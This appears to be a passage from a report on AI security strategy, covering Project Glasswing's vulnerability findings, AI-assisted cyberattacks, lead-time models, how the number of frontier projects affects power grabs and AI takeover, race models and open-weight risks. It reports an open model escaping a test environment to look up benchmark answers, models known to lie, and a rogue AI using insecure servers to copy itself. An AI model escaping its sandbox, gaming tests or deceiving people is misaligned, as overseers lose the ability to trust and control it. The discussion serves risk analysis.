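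Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within one month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier.

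Open-source software was a harder case. Much of the internet runs on it, and volunteers often maintain it. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as severe. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the severe ones and confirmed that 91% were real flaws, though only 62% were severe. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company concluded that the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking and repairing them.

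In November, fixes to open-source software still lagged far behind Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's latest figures, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of findings grew by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed by 15.

Many of the findings may also be worthless. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He judged that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. In October, Anthropic said that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidates. It launched a tool that lets maintainers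 request a scan and sort the results themselves, which shifted work from Anthropic's reviewers to the volunteers.

The 217 fixes appear to cover only open-source software and leave out what the partners repaired in their own products, so the security company VulnCheck is too harsh on the project as a whole when it calls the result "a staggering failure". A company that owns its code can find, check and fix a flaw without persuading anybody else, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws. The list also seems incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

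Attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, and it may be right. But a successful head start would produce the same result, because defenders would have dealt with the flaws before attackers could use them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that defenders ever had a special advantage. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. But the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Both may be right, because a model could be much better at carrying out a whole attack without being much better at finding individual flaws.

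For the lag model, slow repairs matter more than this dispute. A defence is complete only when people have installed it. Anthropic says that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but most of those it reported were still unpatched. The software industry normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, to give users time to install it. A one-month lead would be too short to complete that process even if somebody found every flaw on the first day.

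Glasswing also shows how the same lead could help someone seize power. For a while, Anthropic alone decided who could use a tool it considered too dangerous for the public. It gave the tool to defenders first, as *AI-enabled coups* had recommended for hacking capabilities. A company with worse intentions could have kept the tool for itself and used those months to break into the systems that Anthropic's partners were repairing.

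### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the country might soon see an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that defenders were also working faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

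Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers had combined cheap open models, or access bought from illicit resellers, with software designed to test a client's defences. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. CyberScoop's account of the same announcement adds that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

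This suggests that defence can work but takes a long time. If ordinary precautions would stop nearly all of these attacks, they succeeded because the victims hadn't taken those precautions, and a breakthrough by a leading developer wouldn't have helped much. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a similar point about Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which helps only organisations that invest in defence. Large technology companies do, but many of their customers run their own software on top of what they buy and have to secure it themselves.

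The organisations slowest to improve their defences don't necessarily put the world at risk, because breaking into a dentist's records, for example, won't give anybody control of a country. A careful leader might protect weapons, power grids and laboratories first and accept a lot of crime elsewhere. But it couldn't ignore the rest completely, because a rogue AI could use thousands of poorly protected servers to run copies of itself.

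These attacks also don't show how defenders would fare against the strongest models, since many of the attackers were using cheap ones. In December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation, so November's reassurance about familiar weaknesses may not hold for long.

### Why biology may be different

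The evidence about biological weapons is mostly theoretical. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) counts biotechnology among the fields where attack may have an inherent advantage. It points out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. If so, a leader could know more biology than every attacker and still be unable to protect people.

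Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work, but their conditions help show what makes these attacks hard to defend against. A defender who needs a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen has too many points of attack to cover, so more research by both sides would favour the attacker, as with missiles. Protective masks, clean air and early detection work against many pathogens at once, including unknown ones, so they might give a defender nearly complete coverage.

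Physical defences also lengthen DT, because even a very intelligent AI can't manufacture a billion masks as fast as it can copy a software patch. If governments built these defences before anyone had dangerous AI, part of DT would already be over when the race began.

### Whether leads will grow

A lead measured in months can stay the same while the gap in capability widens. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence and starts six months before its nearest rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI reaches a crossover point, and then very fast for three. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. Its rival, still six months behind, doesn't reach the crossover point until month 15, so for three months the leader has a superintelligence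 while its rival is in the slow phase.

The simple lag model assumes that a completed defence stops any attack, so the size of the capability gap makes no difference. This is one of the model's least realistic assumptions. If a much stronger AI can break through defences that would stop an equally capable one, a wider gap helps a leader that attacks. It also helps a careful leader, because its defences need to stop only much weaker systems.

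Tom Davidson gives a 40% chance that four months of automated AI research would produce as much progress as three years at the earlier pace. A rival four months behind would then lag by about three years' worth of earlier progress, at least until it automated its own research. This gap might last only a few months, but that may be enough, since the leader in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's long-lag case needs only six days to attack.

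Research was already speeding up in 2026. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", published in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss", METR used OpenAI's data to calculate that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

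The uneven success rates matter because the slowest step limits the overall speed of research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 20%, research would be five times as fast. For research to be nine times as fast, AI would have to do about 89% of the work. The fall in error is more direct evidence of acceleration, since it measures results rather than tasks. But it covers one company's models on one measure, and doesn't show whether OpenAI was pulling ahead of its rivals or all of them were accelerating together.

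Rivals seem to catch up quickly. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. By September, models from OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations during tests, although that doesn't prove they matched Mythos. Even downloadable models are only months behind the frontier. Leads also tend to be shorter when there are many projects, because one of them is likely to be close behind the leader.

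These examples mostly involve models that companies have released or whose behaviour they have disclosed. A leader that used its best AI only for its own research could widen its lead without outsiders knowing. The most useful evidence would be the dates on which each company's internal models first passed the same difficult tests. If the gaps between those dates stayed at a few months while progress sped up, the leader's advantage in capability would be growing, and that advantage is what matters for overpowering a rival. If the gaps shrank to weeks, even rapid progress might not leave anyone far ahead. Companies have little reason to publish these dates, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest.

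Researchers could more easily find out whether defence is becoming faster than attack. They could measure the time from the discovery of a serious flaw until most users have installed the repair, and compare it with the time an AI needs to turn the same flaw into a working attack. They could also have a rival's AI search software that a defender's AI has already checked, and count the serious flaws it finds. If repairs became faster than attacks and these second searches found almost nothing, a careful leader would need little or no lead to keep software safe. If repairs kept taking months, the leader would need a lead of months and would have to start the repairs as soon as it had that lead.

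## How the number of frontier projects changes the answer

In November 2026, three companies were close together at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by an independent testing firm, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, about two points apart at scores of around 60. The index combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Positions change quickly. In results published three weeks earlier, Google's best model had 50 points and Anthropic's had 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

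Other developers were months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures a model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap grows by a day every day until the company releases something better, and Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Kimi's gap is small by the standards of recent years. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

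There were three frontier projects in early December if a project has to nearly match the leader, and at least five if it can be up to six months behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a different measure, ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and put six developers in the top tier in March, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The first and sixth were 79 points apart, which means people would prefer the leader's answer to the sixth's about 61% of the time.

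All these counts cover only released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a secret state programme wouldn't appear on any of the lists.

### One, three and six projects

Suppose that each project has a 0.1 probability of failing to align its AI. For power grabs, let a be the probability that a project's leaders attempt one, and b the probability that any particular rival blocks it. With n projects, an attempt gets past all n − 1 rivals with probability (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹. If all these events are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

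1 − [1 − a(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹]ⁿ.

Here are the results with a = 0.1. All the inputs are invented.

| | 1 project | 3 projects | 6 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All align their AI, independent failures | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| All align their AI, failures coincide fully | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A power grab succeeds, b = 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| A power grab succeeds, b = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A power grab succeeds, b = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

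Each new project might attempt a power grab, but it might also block one. When attempts are rare, going from n projects to n + 1 lowers the risk if b, the chance that one project blocks another's attempt, is greater than about 1/(n + 1). A second project doubles the number of projects that might attempt a power grab, so it has to block more than about half of its rival's attempts to lower the risk, while a sixth has to block only more than about one attempt in six.

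However, rivals might not block attempts independently. If they either all block an attempt or all fail to, the risk with b = 0.5 is 0.14 for three projects and 0.26 for six, so adding projects increases the risk. Rivals could succeed or fail together if they all relied on the same regulator to raise the alarm, or if they all built AI that stands aside in a constitutional crisis.

To block a power grab, a rival has to expose the plot or have AI good enough to defend the people the plotters are attacking. Refusing to help is not enough, because after a refusal like Anthropic's, a president can turn to another developer, and is more likely to find a compliant one among six.

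The formula also works for AI takeover if a is the probability that a project's AI is misaligned and tries to take over, and b is the probability that any given rival's AI stops it. With six projects and b = 0.5, the chance of a successful takeover is only 0.02, even though the chance that all six align their AI is 0.53. In most cases where a project fails, a rival's AI prevents the takeover. This is slightly too optimistic, since a rival's AI might also be misaligned and not help. But it shows that the number of projects affects AI takeover and AI-enabled power grabs in much the same way, and that for both, whether every project must succeed depends mainly on how well rivals can stop one another.

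### Merging the Western projects

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading American and allied projects into one, which would train all the most capable models. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say they are unsure, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

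The usual argument for merging projects is that a project without rivals has no reason to rush, but Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit could be modest. Teams inside a single project might still race each other, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competitors also have some reason to be careful. They examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

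A merged project would still have a rival in China. It could pool all the West's computing power and perhaps build a longer lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more from the West, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they would find it hard to defend a pause.

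The effect on model theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could get the government's best security, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than all the projects it replaced combined, it could have more staff and buildings to guard. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would be more likely to prevent theft by weak attackers than by China, which has the skill to get in and would have a stronger motive to try.

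A sole project's effect on power is easier to predict. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems to keep up, but a sole project could keep its best systems for itself. It would have no rivals with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, so a secret loyalty would be easier to hide. It would also be closer to the government, because a president would not have to divide limited attention among several projects. *AI-enabled coups* adds that a sole project would leave few outside experts able to audit its models, and that officials who distrusted those models would have no alternative supplier.

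Good design could reduce some of these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, require the project to publish its risk analyses, and forbid it from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project was very powerful. A monopoly would share its models only while the policy lasted, whereas several companies would have to compete even without one.

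In the illustration, merging three projects into one removes two chances for alignment to fail, but it also removes everybody who could block a power grab. Merging could also make an attempt more likely, because the leaders of a sole project have more to gain from one and less to fear. Davidson thinks several regulated projects would carry the least risk of a coup. Regulators could check each company, and companies could notice if a regulator or a president began to favour one of them.

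Having several projects may also help with alignment, if one of them is careful enough to influence the rest. It might produce convincing evidence that a common training method leads AI to scheme against its developers, or show that a safe method is commercially viable, leaving the others without an excuse for not using it. But customers alone probably won't force the other companies to copy the careful one. They have kept using capable models that were known to lie, and a demonstration that an AI is aligned might be so technical that only a few hundred people could check it. A regulator or an AI security institute could check it on the public's behalf.

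### If only a tenth of AIs were aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for having many AIs even if most are misaligned. They imagine that each new AI able to reach superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case, partly because a weak party can still have influence in a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

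Whether six AIs are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs people need and how likely each AI is to be aligned. If each has an independent 10% chance, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six is aligned, but only about a 0.1% chance that at least four are. Six AIs are then much safer than one if a single aligned AI is enough, but much more dangerous if people need a majority. If each AI instead has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least four of six are aligned is 98%, compared with 90% for a single AI, so six are safer even if people need a majority.

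If the strategy-stealing argument is right that aligned AIs keep whatever share of influence they start with, people can expect a tenth of the future in both worlds. With a single AI, they have a 10% chance of getting everything, whereas with a large population of AIs, they get a tenth fairly reliably. Most people would probably prefer the reliable tenth, since a tenth of a very rich future is plenty to live on, but they would get it only if the misaligned nine-tenths of AIs left them alone.

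Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that if the AIs fought long wars, humanity could become a civilian casualty even with many AIs on its side. They concede that taking the 10% gamble once could be safer if such wars were likely enough.

The thought experiment also works only if each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If all the AIs came from similar training, there might be a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is. A large population would then be no safer than a single AI, and it would add the risk of war.

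Having more AIs makes it harder for any one of them to win outright. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that an attacker has to divide its resources among its targets and strike each before that target's defence is ready. More AIs also mean more possible attackers, which gives each AI more reason to prepare a defence first. If a leader could beat any one rival with probability 0.8, and these contests were independent, it would beat both of two rivals with probability 0.64 and all of five with probability 0.33. In reality the contests would not be independent, since a leader with an unexpectedly fast weapon might beat every rival with it.

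Weaker AIs could also form an alliance against a stronger one, as European powers repeatedly did against whichever state seemed about to dominate the continent. An AI that can beat each of its rivals separately may still lose to all of them together. An alliance takes time to form, so this works best when progress is gradual. If training a new model takes three to six months, a leader three months ahead can complete at most one round of improvement before its rivals catch up. Gradual progress would also give developers time to learn from the first failures, which they wouldn't have if the first very capable AI took control immediately.

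Competition among many AIs could be dangerous in the long run. An AI that spends part of its resources on human welfare will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so the aligned share could shrink even if it starts out large. Strong computer security and a balance of power make it harder for a misaligned leader to take over, but also for an aligned leader to stop misaligned rivals.

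### Whether more rivals mean less care

The illustration assumes each project has a 10% risk of failure, however many projects there are. Economists have built several models in which the risk depends on the number of competitors, but the direction of the effect differs between models.

In Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's 2016 race model, each of n teams chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

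Consider the version in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers s slightly, its chance of winning rises at the rate 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so the benefit is es/μ. The cost is 1/n, because the team's own safety matters only if it wins, which happens one time in n. The two are equal when

s = μ/(ne),

and if this is above 1, every team is fully safe. More teams mean less safety, because each can tell itself that its own carelessness will probably never matter.

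Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches nearly the opposite result. In his model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win a prize, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, the technology destroys everyone. A player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, therefore, all players choose the same level, and the player who most wants to win determines how safe that level can be.

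In Polborn's model, a single developer stays within the safe range, and the danger is greatest with two. Adding more developers reduces the danger, because a small advantage is less likely to win the prize against many rivals, while a catastrophe remains almost as bad for each of them.

The two models differ because their success conditions differ. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so adding a team makes it less likely that any given team's carelessness does harm. Polborn assumes a weakest link, meaning any team's failure can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness is as dangerous in a group of six as in a group of two.

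Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a third model to the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but reduces the lab's chance of commercial leadership. Gan calculates that a lab would accept a month of delay only if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three, and 0.106 with four. Labs therefore race harder when there are more of them, and the period lasts 18 months with three labs, compared with about 28 months with two.

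This table compares the probability of disaster in the three models. The first row uses μ = 2 and e = 1. The second uses one of Polborn's examples, in which the prize is a tenth as large as the loss from a disaster and a competitor with a slight advantage is very likely to win.

| Model | 1 project | 2 projects | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
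| Polborn | 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Gan | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The risk levels in these models mean little, since some are inputs. Gan, for example, fitted the model to a figure of 75% for three labs, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Whether risk rises or falls with the number of labs is more informative, but this also depends on assumptions. Gan's main version assumes that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs share it, so each lab feels responsible for a smaller part. If each additional lab instead brings its own danger, labs may slow down as their number grows, which is closer to Polborn's result. Even then, the total risk rises with every lab from one to five, because the extra labs add more danger than the slower pace removes.

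Polborn's reassuring result also depends on the most reckless player's desire to win staying the same as more players join, but a new entrant may be more reckless than anyone already competing. In a milder version of his example, where advantages are less decisive, the risk falls from 6.7% with two players to 3.9% with six. But if the prize is worth five times as much to one of the six, the risk rises to about 16%. Adding competitors slightly reduces the risk if the newcomers are no more reckless than the existing players, but it also raises the chance that one of them doesn't care about the risk.

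*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms increases the share that goes to speed, and with it the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing. Dziuda's explanation (UChicago Harris, 2026) is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

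The critical number affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes the result safer, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. When there are more firms than that, it makes the result more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make the result more dangerous in an industry of two or three firms and safer in an industry of ten. The model doesn't show whether the real AI industry is above or below the critical number.

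None of these models includes power grabs of the kind Hadshar and Davidson worry about. They support merging projects to make development more careful, but a government that relied on these models alone might create a single project whose leaders nobody could block.

### Whether one developer's restraint spreads

A careful developer might persuade its rivals to slow down by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn expect rivals to respond this way if the commitment is credible. Gan finds that it depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if

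Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize for leading the market, B is what each lab is worth without the prize, and N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with six, more than 24 times B. Otherwise the rivals speed up. One company's restraint is thus more likely to spread in a small industry.

Restraint also depends on what firms know about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes restraint harder. They model two firms that can change their pace of development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is small, the firms race. If it is large, they hold back even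 without a regulator. If it is moderate, they may do either. A firm that can hide its newest models for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to stop holding back.

The two results differ mainly because the teams in the older model choose once and can't react afterwards. Companies that release several AI models a year can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation in 2026. But it has only two firms. With six, each would have to watch five others, any of which might be the first to break away.

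### What happened in the laboratory

In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published experiments on a game much like Hirshleifer's island. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest number in the group. In dollars, a player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number when everybody else chose 7, so the players had no conflict of interest and only had to trust each other.

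In groups of 14 to 16, few players chose 1 at first, but the lowest number chosen fell to 1 within a few rounds, and most of the other players then lowered theirs too. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. Suppose every other player will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is worth the risk only if there is at least a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. In a pair, you need to be 50% confident that your partner will choose 7. The confidence you need in each other player rises to about 71% in a group of three, 87% in a group of six, and 95% in a group of 15. The frontier in late 2026 has three to six projects, which puts it between the pairs that mostly succeeded and the large groups that failed.

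AI companies have some advantages over the players in the experiment because they can talk to each other, sign agreements and let auditors in. They also face the same few rivals year after year, as the fixed pairs did. And a government can set a minimum standard for all of them.

In other ways, developers are worse off than the players. A player who chose 1 gained nothing from the others, whereas a developer that neglects safety may take its rivals' customers. Polborn adds this kind of competition to the weakest-link game, and it can make carelessness profitable even when all the developers trust each other. The players also saw the lowest number after each round, so a pair that began badly could recover. Developers can't observe one another's safety work nearly as well, and if the least careful one is careless enough, they may not get a chance to recover.

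## How open weights change the answer

A count of frontier projects leaves out people who can run a powerful model without having built one. A model's weights are the numbers, often trillions of them, learned in training, that determine its behavior. If the developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, train it further and share it.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, calls a model open source only if its training data and code are released along with its weights, so that others can study and rebuild it. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines gives the training data details that the standard definition of open source requires.

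A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and users can often train that away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing power. Some models refuse little to begin with. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

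Developers also can't recall a flawed model once people have downloaded its weights. In August 2026, people learned that Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot has since released a successor, but anyone who downloaded K3 can keep using it.

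With open weights, the actors to constrain include everyone who can run the model, not just a handful of companies. Suppose a million people could each use it to attempt some catastrophe, and their chances of success were independent. For a 95% chance that none succeeded, each person's chance would have to be no more than about one in 20 million. Nobody could vet users well enough to achieve that, so safety would have to come from limits on what the model can do, from attacks costing more than users can afford, or from defences that work against any attacker.

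Advocates of open weights want developers to give up some of this control. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," he writes. He adds that Mozilla began as a response to a single company's attempt to control how people reached the web, and he sees something similar happening in AI. AISI, whose job is to look for dangers, also lists benefits for users, who can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it.

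### How far open models lag behind

Every estimate of the lag compares an open model with earlier closed models. Epoch AI, unlike Raschka, allows for uncertainty in the scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. A stricter version of its test requires the open model to have the higher estimated score.

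Other studies compare narrower abilities. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates nine public benchmarks from eight whose questions are secret. AISI ran its own hacking exercises. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
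|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall scores, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall scores, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

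The private benchmarks probably measure general ability better, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more, and warns that its own figure may be too low.

In hacking, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier.

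In the lag model, a careful developer is safe if it finishes its defence within the lag plus the attack time. With a lag of five months and an attack that takes days, defenders have a little over five months after a closed model first acquires a dangerous ability. That is long enough for most users to install an ordinary patch, but too short for much open-source software, as Project Glasswing showed.

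A software fix can help attackers who study it before users install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open model GLM-5.3 used fixes this way to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

The lag also limits how long a careful leader can pause. If the closed companies stopped for a year to work on safety, open developers who kept up their usual pace would catch up within months and then overtake them. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers comes from harvesting the outputs of American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. If so, a pause by the leaders would slow those developers too, and better protection against copying would lengthen the lag.

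### What computing power still prevents

Weights cost nothing to copy, but running them is expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 19 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Many universities and criminal gangs could rent 20 such chips, but very few organisations could rent enough to compete with a frontier company.

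Even China has difficulty matching the largest American sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the country's largest AI data centres. They inferred its power capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment on its roofs, and its chips from Huawei's sales. The result was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

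If one copy of a published model needed 20 H100s, Horinger could run about 4,000 copies of it and Colossus 2 about 57,000. Colossus 2 would then have about 14 times as many copies working on a problem.

The national totals are just as uneven. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and think export controls will probably keep it from catching up.

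These shortages matter for anything that needs scale, such as training a better model, running an economy or automating a large army, but much less for a single cheap act. The attacks on Firefox cost about as much as a laptop. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed model that performed similarly. Limited computing power also protects people only temporarily, since the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

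### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material, instead of training one to refuse. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version that kept the material and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

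The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps partly because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the cuts could affect only what it learned after K3. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve and its customers want.

Knowledge about biological weapons may be easier to separate from what customers want. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch after filtering out text on dual-use biology. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of such material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Their other abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through a search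 tool. They were also small, with about a four-hundredth of Kimi's parameters, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.

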